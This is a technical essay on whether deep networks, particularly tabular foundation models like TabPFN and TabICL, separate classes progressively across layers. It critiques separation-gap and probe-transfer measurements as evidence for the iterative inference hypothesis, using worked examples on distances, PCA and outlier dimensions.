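# Do deep networks separate classes progressively across depth? Separation gaps, probe transfer and the iterative inference hypothesis

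## Class structure inside a network, and what iterative inference claims

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a spreadsheet, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using constants called weights that are set during training. In classification, the last layer gives a score for each class, such as "cat" and "dog", or "will repay" and "will default". The network might separate the classes a little at every layer, or the classes might stay mixed until one layer separates them. Which of these happens bears on how many layers a network needs, whether it could use one layer repeatedly, and whether a partly formed decision can be read from its middle layers.

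The list of numbers that a layer produces for an example is that example's representation, or embedding. Two numbers mark a point on a plane, three mark a point in a room, and several hundred mark a point in a space that nobody can picture but where distances work the same way. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the origin to the two points, so it ignores the arrows' lengths. The points (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. Because spaces with hundreds of dimensions contain a lot of noise, researchers often first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most.

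Besides measuring distances, researchers can look for classes inside a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's representations to predict the class. A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space, so a good score means that the class is easy to read at that layer. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

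In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces its input. A residual connection instead adds the layer's output to its input, so a representation h becomes h + F(h), where F is the function the layer computes. All the layers then add to one running total, which researchers call the residual stream in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

### How tabular foundation models work

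A tabular foundation model is a transformer that can classify the rows of a table it wasn't trained on, without changing its weights. The best-known one is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained entirely on artificial tables in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. Their generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, passes random noise through it, and picks some points in the graph as columns and one as the label. For each table, they hid the labels of some rows and trained the network to predict them. They trained each model on about 100 million tables. The network learns a general procedure for using labelled rows to predict the labels of unlabelled ones.

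The trained model takes a whole table as input. The support set is the rows with known labels, say 500 past loans marked as repaid or defaulted. The query set is the rows to predict, say 20 new applicants, with their labels left blank. The model predicts the query labels in a single pass through its layers. TabPFN keeps a separate representation for every cell of the table. Its layers use attention, which mixes information between representations. Each cell draws on the other cells in its row, then on the cells in the same column of other rows. TabICL, a competing design, first compresses each row into one vector and works with whole rows from then on.

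Support and query rows provide different evidence about class structure. A support row is input with its label, so its representation can trivially reveal the class at the first layer. A query row is input without one, so anything its representation reveals about the class must come from the features and the network's computation.

Tabular models suit this question because, in classification, their task is always to separate classes. They take those classes from the support set, so a researcher can run the same frozen network on dozens of unrelated tables and measure how far apart the classes are at each layer. An image classifier also has a fixed target, but it has only the classes from its training. A language model has no such target, because the right next piece of text changes at every position, and some of what it computes at one position helps predict words much further on. *The Remarkable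 Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes a stretch of layers in which probes get much better at reading features while the model makes little progress towards predicting its next word.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer on the support rows of 49 datasets and tested it on the query rows. In the second version of TabPFN, mean accuracy stayed near chance through most of the network, then jumped from 0.47 to 0.78 between layers 8 and 9. In the second version of TabICL, a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar rows already reached 0.824 after the first of the twelve main blocks, compared with 0.864 for the final prediction. The two models end at nearly the same accuracy, so similar final results can follow very different progress across layers. TabPFN's low early scores call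 for some caution, because a probe fitted to support rows may come to depend on the labels those rows carry, which the query rows lack.

### Three claims about depth

People often conflate three claims about depth. Progressive separation is the geometric claim that classes lie further apart, relative to their spread, after each successive layer. Cumulative enrichment is a claim about information, that each layer adds class-relevant features and preserves those already present. The iterative inference hypothesis is about the kind of computation the layers perform. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that successive layers of a residual network make small updates to one shared representation, each improving the prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes the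 input to each layer as a guess at the final output, and the layer as reducing the error in that guess.

Separation can rise without any enrichment. Suppose a network represents each of four borrowers as a single number. One layer puts the two who repaid at 1 and 3 and the two who defaulted at 7 and 9, so the average distance is 6 between classes and 2 within them. The next layer moves the first pair to 1.5 and 2.5 and the second to 7.5 and 8.5. The classes are now better separated, because the average distance between them is still 6 while the distance within them has fallen to 1. But the layer has added no information about who repays, since a cutoff at 5 classifies all four borrowers correctly both before and after the change. A layer can even raise separation by losing information, as when it removes a weak, noisy feature that adds more to the spread within classes than to the distance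 between them.

Trained image classifiers do something similar. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a 19-layer network without residual connections on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Linear probes reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7 and gained very little in the remaining layers, although the class clusters contracted there and their centres moved apart. The researchers also trained probes to recognise ten classes from a different collection. In most experiments, these probes did best just before the late layers and worse within them. The demonstrated loss was therefore of information about other classes, which is weaker evidence against enrichment than a loss of features for the original task would be.

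A comparison between networks gives similar evidence. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained one image architecture with nine different objectives. Every objective that beat the standard one on the original task also separated the classes more strongly in the last layer before the output, and most of the resulting features were less useful for other tasks. The standard objective gave 77.0% accuracy on the original task and 60.3% when a linear classifier used the features to distinguish car models. An objective based on cosine similarity gave 77.9% and 36.7%. This result compares different networks at one depth, so it supports the point about successive layers only by analogy.

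Separation and enrichment can also occur together without iterative inference. For example, a network with three layers could sort photographs of cars from photographs of dogs. Every representation has three slots, all zero at the start, and a residual connection lets each layer add to them. The first layer writes a score for round outlines into slot one. The second writes a score for wheels into slot two. The third combines these and writes a score for "car" into slot three. If the average car and the average dog differ by 1 in the first slot, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the distance between the class averages grows from 1 to 2.2 to 4.6 (the square roots of 1, 5 and 21), while the overall spread grows only from 1 to 1.4 to 1.7.

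The classes separate at every layer of this network, and every layer adds a useful feature without disturbing an earlier one. But the wheel score is not an early estimate of the car score. The output step reads slot three, so the network has no prediction to improve until its last layer has run. Under iterative estimation, as Greff and colleagues describe it, a given unit stands for the same quantity from layer to layer and only the estimate improves. The three-slot network has residual connections but does not meet that condition. It is a simplified example, but Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe similar structure in real image networks, where a car detector draws on wheels and windows and a dog-head detector on eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

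The claims are also separate in the other direction, because a network could refine its prediction by removing information. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers of language models add to the residual stream over roughly 100,000 pieces of text. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly did not. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction, so the opposition is unlikely to be a coincidence. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that do not fit. That would be a kind of refinement, and it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that layers only add and preserve information.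 However, the study did not track class-relevant features, and the layers may mostly cancel material that no classifier would need.

### The circuit hypothesis

The car detector fits a different account of how networks compute. According to the circuit hypothesis, each capability is carried out by a circuit, a small subnetwork of specialised components. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this into three tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. A circuit on its own should perform the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to perform it, and the circuit should contain no superfluous connections. Two circuits built by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although all four were far from random subnetworks. Language models therefore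 do contain specialised parts, but these are less sharply separated from the rest of the model than an ideal circuit would be.

Tabular models also show signs that layers differ in function. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, disabled attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) one at a time in a version of TabPFN that predicts quantities. When the task was to compute a × b + c from three columns, disabling one head in the first layer disturbed the output about five times as much as disabling any other head. On a second task with 50 columns, the same head mattered most, this time near the end of the network. Two artificial datasets cannot establish a general rule, and neither involved classes. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) also reports that layers differ in function. Probes can read intermediate results of a calculation,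 and the content of the solution appears early, before later layers reshape it into the form the output step requires.

Evidence for circuits does not automatically count against iterative inference. A specialised head can make a small correction to a shared running total, and a network can work differently at different depths. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that in image networks, early layers change the representation heavily and later ones refine it. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages for language models: joining fragments of text into words and names, building features, combining the outputs of many components into a prediction, and sharpening the result. Their scheme allows for both specialised parts and gradual refinement. Showing that layers differ in function therefore does not establish how much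 of their work is refinement.

### From two measurements to a hypothesis

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of six tabular models, base part of their case for iterative inference on two measurements. The separation gap is the average distance between examples of different classes minus the average distance between examples of the same class, at one layer. It generally rises with depth. Probe transfer tests a probe trained on one layer on the representations of another. Probes from early layers work better on later layers than probes from late layers do on earlier ones. Balef and colleagues take the rising gap to show that the models push classes apart step by step, and the asymmetry in transfer to show that each layer adds features while keeping the old ones. They conclude that the two results "strongly support the iterative inference hypothesis", because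 each layer's contribution is incremental. They also have more direct evidence from experiments that skip and repeat layers, but whether these two measurements support the hypothesis is a separate question.

The three-slot network never refines a prediction, yet both measurements would come out just as they did in the tabular models. Its separation gap rises at every layer. A probe trained after the first layer relies on slot one, which is still intact after the third layer. A probe trained after the third layer relies mostly on slot three, which is empty after the first.

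## The separation gap: how it is computed and what it responds to

In a 2026 ICML paper, Balef and colleagues measured the separation gap after every layer of six tabular models. They used 49 tables with two classes each. Fifteen tables, with 748 to 10,000 rows, came from TabArena, a benchmark of real prediction tasks. Their tasks include predicting which customers will leave a bank and which companies will go bankrupt. The other 34 came from PMLBmini, a collection of small tables with 32 to 500 rows.

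| Model | Parameters | Main layers | Vectors | Normalises the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 25.8 million | 12 | one per row | yes |
| TabPFN v2 | 7.2 million | 12 | one per cell or small group of cells | yes |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 10.7 million | 24 | one per cell or small group of cells | yes |
| TabICL | 27.1 million | 12 | one per row | no |
| LimiX-2M | 2.4 million | 12 | one per cell | yes |
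| LimiX-16M | 16.5 million | 12 | one per cell | no |

The last column shows whether a layer rescales the running total to a standard size after adding to it. This rescaling affects the distances between representations.

In the four models without a single vector per row, each feature (or small group of features) has its own vector, as does the label cell, which is blank in query rows. Balef and colleagues computed the gap separately for support and query rows, and in these four models also for feature and label vectors.

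The cells of a row exchange information, so a support row's label can reach its feature vectors in the first layer. Even the gap between the feature vectors of support rows may therefore partly reflect labels the model received as input.

### The definition

With D for average distance, the separation gap at a given layer is:

gap = D_between − D_within

The four borrowers from the earlier example, at 1, 3, 7 and 9, have an average distance of 6 between classes and 2 within them, so their gap is 4.

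The study's appendix formally defines the separation gap as inter-class distance minus intra-class distance, using either cosine or Euclidean distance, so a larger gap means better separation. The main text is less precise. It describes the gap as the difference between intra-class and inter-class distances, which suggests the opposite order, and it mentions cosine similarities, which fall as vectors turn away from each other. Either change alone would give well-separated classes a negative gap, but the two together would cancel out.

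Balef and colleagues estimated the averages from 100 randomly drawn pairs of rows, after a PCA step to reduce noise. This gives a rough estimate for a single table. If cosine distances have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 100 independent pairs has a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. Estimates for the smallest tables are even rougher, because ten-fold cross-validation on a table of 32 rows leaves only three or four query rows at a time, which form at most six different pairs. Small fluctuations in one table's curve therefore mean little, but the average over folds and tables is much steadier.

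### Why tighter classes can leave the gap unchanged

The gap is a difference and not a ratio, which limits what it can detect. The algebra is simplest for squared Euclidean distances. Call the means of the two classes μA and μB, and write ‖μA − μB‖ for the distance between them. Let vA and vB be the total variances of the classes, meaning the average squared distance of a class's points from their own mean. For two points drawn at random, the average squared distance is:

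- 2vA if both come from class A
- 2vB if both come from class B
- ‖μA − μB‖² + vA + vB if one comes from each class

The variances add up because both points deviate from their means independently. If the classes have equally many rows, half of all same-class pairs come from each class, so the within-class average is vA + vB. Subtracting it from the between-class average cancels both variances:

gap = ‖μA − μB‖²

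With squared distances and balanced classes, the gap depends only on how far apart the class means are, so a layer can pull each class into a much tighter cluster without changing the gap.

Suppose the squared distance between the class means is 4 and a layer reduces the total variance of each class from 4 to 0.5. The last two rows of the table below also assume that each class follows a bell curve along a single dimension.

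| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance within classes | 8 | 1 |
| Average squared distance between classes | 12 | 5 |
| Gap | 4 | 4 |
| Within-class divided by between-class distance | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Points classified correctly by a cutoff midway between the means | 69% | 92% |
| Gap with ordinary (unsquared) distances | 0.54 | 1.22 |

The classes overlap heavily before the layer and only slightly after it. The ratio reflects this improvement, but the gap in squared distances does not.

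The study uses unsquared Euclidean distances, for which the identity is not exact. Tightening the classes does raise the gap measured this way, as the last row of the table shows. But if the classes in this example shrank to single points, the gap would reach 2, the distance between the means, and it could grow further only if the means moved apart.

The ordinary gap also responds to differences between classes other than differences in their means. Suppose that every member of one class is at 0, while half of the other class is at −1 and half at 1. The means are equal, so the gap in squared distances is 0. But the ordinary gap is 0.5, because the average distance is 1 between the classes, 0 within the first class and 1 within the second. For classes of equal size, the ordinary gap is half the energy distance, which is zero only if the two classes have the same distribution.

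### What the cosine gap measures

The study's main results use cosine distance, which doesn't change when every vector is rescaled to length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two unit vectors at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, twice their cosine distance of 1 − cos θ. The earlier algebra therefore carries over, and for balanced classes the cosine gap is half the squared Euclidean distance between the average unit vectors of the two classes.

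An average of unit vectors has length 1 only if they all point in the same direction. The more they scatter, the more they cancel out, and the shorter their average becomes. If the average vectors of both classes have length r and the angle between them is φ, then:

cosine gap = r²(1 − cos φ)

The cosine gap responds when the vectors of a class align. Suppose the average vectors of two classes are perpendicular and both have length 0.5. The gap is then 0.25. If a layer aligns the vectors within each class until the averages have length 0.9, the gap rises to 0.81, although the averages are still perpendicular.

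In this example, the average cosine distance between rows of different classes is exactly 1 both before and after. The gap rises only because the average distance within classes falls from 0.75 to 0.19. A cosine gap can rise because rows of different classes move apart, because rows of the same class move closer together, or both. The rising gap therefore does not establish Balef and colleagues' conclusion that the models "incrementally increase the distance between samples from different classes". Plotting the two averages separately would show which change is occurring.

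### Scale, shared offsets and unequal classes

Other changes can alter the gap without making the classes any easier to tell apart. The simplest is a change of scale. If a layer multiplies every vector by 3, the Euclidean gap triples and the squared Euclidean gap grows ninefold, but the cosine gap and all ratios of distances stay the same.

How much this matters depends on the model. In TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5 and LimiX-2M, each layer ends by normalising the running total without a learned scale, so all vectors have the same length after every layer. Squared Euclidean distance is then a fixed multiple of cosine distance, at least before the PCA step. TabPFN v1 also normalises the total but then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can reintroduce some differences in length.

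TabICL and LimiX-16M normalise only the input to each computation, not the running total, so the running total can grow in length from layer to layer and the Euclidean gap can grow with it. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies the later model TabPFN-3, reports that the lengths of that model's representations vary substantially with depth.

Cosine distance has a different weakness, which is its sensitivity to shared offsets. Adding the same vector to every point leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged but can change the angles drastically. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every coordinate moves them to (11, 10) and (10, 11), where their cosine distance is about 0.005. If each point stands for a tight class, the cosine gap has almost vanished, even though the Euclidean distance between the classes is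 the same. A layer that removes a shared offset can likewise increase the gap sharply without moving the classes farther apart. A PCA projection fitted to all layers together cannot prevent this, because the offset may differ from layer to layer.

Another result from the study suggests that offsets may matter here. Balef and colleagues compared whole layers using cosine similarity and linear CKA, which measures whether two layers arrange the same rows in a similar pattern. Some pairs of layers had high cosine similarity but low CKA. The researchers suggest that attention heads may stretch certain dimensions. A large offset shared by all rows would also produce this difference, because it would dominate the cosine similarity, whereas CKA removes it by subtracting the mean. The result does not show which explanation is correct.

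Unequal class sizes cause a further problem, because the variances no longer cancel. Let p be the share of rows in class A and q the share in class B. In a large table, a random same-class pair comes from class A with probability p²/(p² + q²), so the average squared distance within classes is 2(p²vA + q²vB)/(p² + q²). Subtracting this from the between-class average, and using p + q = 1, gives:

gap = ‖μA − μB‖² + (p − q)(vB − vA)/(p² + q²)

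The extra term is zero if the classes have the same size or the same variance. If class A holds 95% of the rows, the factor (p − q)/(p² + q²) is 0.99. The gap is then almost exactly the squared distance between the means, plus the variance of the minority class, minus the variance of the majority class.

Even when the two class means coincide, the gap depends on the class variances. It is about 2 if the majority class has a variance of 1 and the minority a variance of 3, and about −2 if the variances are swapped. The gap changes sign even though one class is a tight cluster inside a looser one in both cases. The cosine gap includes the same variance term, halved.

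TabArena includes tables of Taiwanese and Polish companies in which bankrupt firms are a small minority. If a layer spread out the bankrupt firms but not the solvent ones, the gap would rise even if the average of each group stayed in place. Computing the within-class distance separately for each class and then averaging over the classes would remove this effect.

### The gap in tabular models

In all six models, the gap generally rose with depth but fluctuated somewhat. Balef and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations may come from nonlinear structure that the measure cannot fully capture. They also write in their discussion that each successive layer increases the distance between classes, but the fluctuating curves do not support that claim for every layer.

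A wider gap also does not necessarily mean a better prediction. The last layer of the tabular models widened the gap, but removing that layer did less harm than removing the last layer typically does in language models. At least some of the late separation therefore contributes little to the ranking of the query rows.

The gap between the label vectors of support rows started high because these vectors already contained the label, so this early gap is not evidence of inference.

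The gap between label vectors also developed slightly later than the gap between feature vectors. Balef and colleagues think this suggests that the models first make the features separable and then the labels. That is plausible, but the design alone would cause some delay in query rows, because the label cell of a query row starts out blank and has to get any information about that row from the row's feature cells.

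#### The early gap in LimiX-2M

LimiX-2M already had a large gap in its early layers, probably because of how it encodes numbers. TabPFN v2 converts each number into a vector with a single linear map, so the vectors for a column all lie on a straight line. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LimiX-2M*, prove that without position signals, the resulting matrix has rank at most 2, so it uses at most two independent directions. LimiX-2M instead passes each number through a set of bump-shaped functions, each of which responds strongly only near a particular value. Wang and colleagues found that its early layers use more independent directions than those of TabPFN v2.

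For example, suppose borrowers who default have very low or very high values of some feature, coded −1 and 1, and those who repay have the value 0. If the feature is represented on a straight line, the class means coincide and the gap in squared distances is 0. If it is represented by three narrow bumps centred on −1, 0 and 1, the defaulters are encoded as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the others as (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between the class means and the gap are then both 1.5, before any attention layer has run.

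The encoding makes the difference between classes detectable by a measure based on class means, but it adds no information, because the original numbers already determined the class. The order of operations may also contribute, since LimiX-2M compares rows before it mixes features, while TabPFN v2 mixes features first. But if the encoding explains most of the early gap, the relative heights of the models' curves are weak evidence of how much their layers separate the classes.

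#### The jump in TabPFN v2

In TabPFN v2, the gap jumped noticeably at layer 5. Biloš and colleagues found that clear class structure appears much later in the same model when measured by the silhouette score, a relative of the separation gap. For each row, the silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to other rows of its class and b is the average distance to rows of the nearest other class. The score rose together with the accuracy of their probes, which, as described earlier, jumped between layers 8 and 9 (counted from 0).

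The division could explain part of the discrepancy. If the average cosine distance is 0.01 within classes and 0.02 between them, the gap is 0.01, and a row with these distances has a silhouette score of 0.5. If a layer removes a shared offset and the distances become 0.1 and 0.2, the gap grows tenfold but the score stays at 0.5. So a jump at layer 5 might reflect a general change in angles more than a sudden separation of the classes.

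The two studies also differ in their tasks and vectors. Biloš and colleagues included tables with up to ten classes, while the main results of Balef and colleagues cover only binary tasks and treat feature vectors and label vectors separately. Computing both measures on the same vectors would show whether the division causes the difference in results.

#### More than two classes

Balef and colleagues repeated the measurement on six TabArena tasks with more than two classes. The gap again increased with depth in all models, which they regard as further evidence for iterative inference. With several balanced classes, however, the gap in squared distances is the average squared distance over all pairs of class means, and one distant class can dominate it. Suppose that two of three classes coincide and the third is 6 away from both. The gap is the average of 0, 36 and 36, which is 24. If the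 third class moves to a distance of 9, the gap rises to 54, but the first two classes are still indistinguishable.

They also measured the gap in regression, where the target is a number, using six tasks and the four models that support regression (TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5 and both versions of LimiX). They sorted the target values into ten bins and treated each bin as a class. The gap generally rose here too, but they caution that a larger gap does not necessarily mean better predictions, because the bins are only an approximation.

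The bins also ignore the order of the numbers. Two houses with nearly the same price can fall into neighbouring bins, and the measure then puts them in different classes, just as it does the cheapest and the most expensive house. A good regression model might place similar prices close together, but this would raise its score very little.

#### Measures that do not depend on scale

Gong and colleagues provide further evidence that the general rise is real. They divided the spread of the class means around the overall mean by the spread of the query rows around their class means. Changing the scale or adding a shared offset does not affect this ratio. It generally rose with depth in TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5 and both versions of TabICL, although the timing and size of the increase differed. Three of these four models are among the six in which Balef and colleagues measured the gap, so scale and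 offsets are unlikely to fully explain the gap's rise in at least those three.

The rise need not be steady. Gong and colleagues measured a margin in TabPFN-3 on 105 tables with more than two classes. At each layer, they averaged the support rows of each class into a prototype and computed the cosine similarity between each query row and every prototype. The margin is the difference between the two highest similarities, so it measures how clearly one class stands out, whether or not that class is correct.

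| Layer (counted from 0) | 0 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.055 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| Query rows closest to the correct prototype | 63.4% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 73.9% | 77.0% |

The margin and correct matches both fell between layers 9 and 13, so class separation in this model did not improve at every stage. More than half of the total increase in the margin came after layer 20, but less than a quarter of the increase in correct matches did. Because the margin is based on cosine similarity, a change in a shared offset could account for some of its late growth. The late layers may also be making the model's existing choices more distinct, including the wrong ones.

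## Reducing dimensions with PCA before distances are taken

The separation gap compares average distances, and distances become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. Balef and colleagues list parameter counts that suggest the representations in the six tabular models have between 96 and 512 coordinates. They therefore apply PCA before measuring distances, which can reduce noise but also change the shape of the curve.

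### Why distances blur in high dimensions

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over coordinates, so every coordinate that carries no information about the class adds noise. Suppose two classes follow bell curves centred at −2 and 2 in one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and all other coordinates are pure noise with the same standard deviation. Each coordinate adds 2 on average to the squared distance between any two points, and the informative one adds another 16 if the points belong to different classes.

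| Number of coordinates | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance within classes | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average squared distance between classes | 18 | 216 | 2,016 |
| Chance that a between-class pair is further apart than a within-class pair | 96% | 65% | 55% |
| Gap in squared distances | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Gap in ordinary distances | 2.87 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Gap in cosine distances | 1.82 | 0.077 | 0.008 |

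The gap in squared distances stays at 16 because the noise cancels out, but it becomes hard to estimate. With 100 pairs of each kind, its standard error grows from about 1 to about 13. The gaps in ordinary and cosine distances shrink even when the averages are exact. A cutoff at 0 in the informative coordinate still classifies 98% of points correctly in all three cases, and a linear probe with enough training rows would learn that cutoff.

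This blurring is called distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved that if the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average as dimensions are added, the farthest point becomes barely farther away than the nearest. They found that the effect can appear with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, most of which are around 25 and none below 20. Beyer and colleagues describe an exception for data that form tight clusters, where a point's own cluster can remain clearly closer than the others.

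Distances can still be informative when they concentrate. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examines when noise changes which of two points is closer to a third. In high dimensions, the true order is preserved if the difference between the true squared distances grows faster than the square root of the number of dimensions. The fixed difference of 16 in the table does not meet this condition. Noise does the most harm when few coordinates distinguish the classes. If the classes instead differ by 0.5 in each of 1,000 coordinates, points from different classes are only about 6% further apart than points from the same class, but a between-class pair is further apart than a within-class pair 97% of the time.

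### What the procedure does

Balef and colleagues pooled the representations from all layers, randomly drew 5,000 of them, and fitted one PCA to this sample. They kept the leading components (the directions of greatest variance) that account for 95% of the variance, projected every layer's representations onto them, and measured distances there. A draw spread evenly across layers would include about 400 representations per layer in a 12-layer model and about 200 in the 24-layer TabPFN-2.5.

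They published curves for cosine distance with and without PCA, but for Euclidean distance only with PCA, although they consider Euclidean distance especially sensitive to noise. They report that PCA gives a clearer signal and makes class separation more visible, and they mention no reversal of the trend. The two curves with PCA share one projection, so agreement between them cannot show that the projection is harmless.

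A 95% threshold may remove less noise than it seems to. The average squared distance between two random points is twice their total variance, so keeping 95% of the variance also keeps 95% of the average squared distance in the pooled data. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, one component has a variance of 5 and the others each have a variance of 1, so the threshold would keep 950 components and nearly all the noise. PCA works better when the noise directions have little variance. It can also remove much more than 5% of the variance from a single layer that differs from the rest.

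PCA also normally subtracts the mean of the data, which can change cosine distances greatly. The cosine curves may therefore be clearer partly because of this subtraction, as well as because of noise removal. Subtracting the mean while keeping every component would separate the two effects.

### Class differences that PCA discards

PCA ranks directions by variance and ignores class labels. Suppose a layer represents each borrower by two numbers. The first tracks the size of the loan and has a variance of 99, with the same distribution in both classes. The second is 1 for borrowers who repaid and −1 for those who defaulted, so its variance is 1 if the classes are equally large. Loan size accounts for 99% of the variance, so a 95% threshold keeps only that direction. The gap in squared distances falls from 4 to 0, although a linear probe on the original numbers would classify every borrower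 correctly.

Networks can represent equally useful features very unevenly. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to report two independent yes-or-no features, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. In similar experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a hard feature appeared on the third principal component when the network also learned one easy feature, but was difficult to see in a plot of the leading components when it learned four.

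These experiments show that variance is a poor guide to a feature's importance, which affects distances even without PCA. They do not show that PCA would have erased a feature with 5% of the variance, because a 95% threshold might well retain it. PCA is more likely to remove a feature entirely in an early layer, where the class difference may still be small. If a later layer amplifies that difference enough for PCA to keep it, the gap will jump even though a probe could already have read the class in the earlier layer.

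### One fit for all layers

Variance grows with the square of length, so if one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's but otherwise similar, they contribute a hundred times as much variance to a pooled fit. Suppose vector lengths grow by the same factor from each layer to the next and are ten times as great in layer 12 as in layer 1. Ignoring differences between the layers' averages, the first five layers together then contribute only 4.7% of the variance, less than PCA discards.

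In the worst case, these five layers vary only in directions that the later layers do not use, and PCA removes all their class differences. The gap would then start at zero and rise with depth even if every layer separated the classes equally well. Residual connections make this less likely, because the activations of later layers include what earlier layers added. But the variation from earlier layers can still be small compared with what the later layers add.

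Such growth is common in language models. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that vector lengths grow roughly exponentially with depth. Adding an update half as long as the running total, at right angles to it, makes the total 12% longer. Twelve such updates make it 3.8 times as long. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that transformers that normalise only the input to each computation depend far more on a vector's direction than on its length. Lengths can therefore grow without much effect on what the next layer computes.

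TabICL and LimiX-16M have this design, so they are the most likely of the six models to show the problem. The other four normalise the running total, but layers whose vectors have equal lengths can still differ in variance. The average squared length of a layer's vectors is the squared length of their mean plus their total variance. If the mean accounts for 99% of the average squared length in an early layer and 50% in a late one, the late layer still has 50 times the variance.

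The total variance in a pooled fit also includes differences between the layers' mean vectors, which don't measure how rows within a layer differ from one another. If these differences make up half the total, discarding 5% of the total variance can remove 10% of the variation among rows within layers.

The pooled mean creates a separate problem for cosine distance, because subtracting it leaves each layer's own offset from that mean in place. Suppose three layers arrange two classes identically, at 1 and −1 in the second coordinate, but have offsets of 10, 20 and 30 in the first. Subtracting the pooled mean of 20 leaves these positions:

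| Layer | Positions of the two classes | Cosine distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) | 0.02 |
| 2 | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 2 |
| 3 | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.02 |

The middle layer seems to separate the classes a hundred times better than the others, but only because its mean coincides with the pooled mean. This example produces a bump, so the effect could explain a jump or fluctuation more easily than a steady rise.

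These are all possibilities to check, and nobody has shown that they distort the study's results. The cosine curves without PCA involve no discarded directions and no pooled mean, so neither can explain a rise in those curves. They are only a partial control, because the raw vectors keep their full offsets and the curves do not cover Euclidean distance. In TabICL and LimiX-16M, a rising Euclidean gap could reflect growing vectors, the pooled fit, better separation, or a combination.

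### Outlier dimensions

Some transformers have a few coordinates whose values are far larger or more variable than the rest. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) calls these rogue dimensions and examines them in four language models with 768 coordinates per representation. In the last layer of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A value that large in every vector makes the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which pushes all cosine distances towards zero.

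An outlier dimension can also determine which pairs look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from the second-to-last layer of the language model BERT and recomputed the cosine similarities between words. The new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones, compared with 99.9% for the same test in the model's initial embedding layer. A curve of cosine distance across BERT's layers would therefore reflect almost the whole representation at the start but little more than one coordinate near the end. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

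The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity do not necessarily affect a model's predictions most. Timkey and van Schijndel showed this by setting individual coordinates to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed.

PCA gives outlier dimensions priority because they have so much variance. In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found 70% to 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. They also measured this share at every layer of the small language model Pythia-160M:

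| Layer (counted from 0) | Embedding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 5% | 21% | 59% | 93% | 92% | 78% | 45% | 64% |

In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so the concentration is a product of training.

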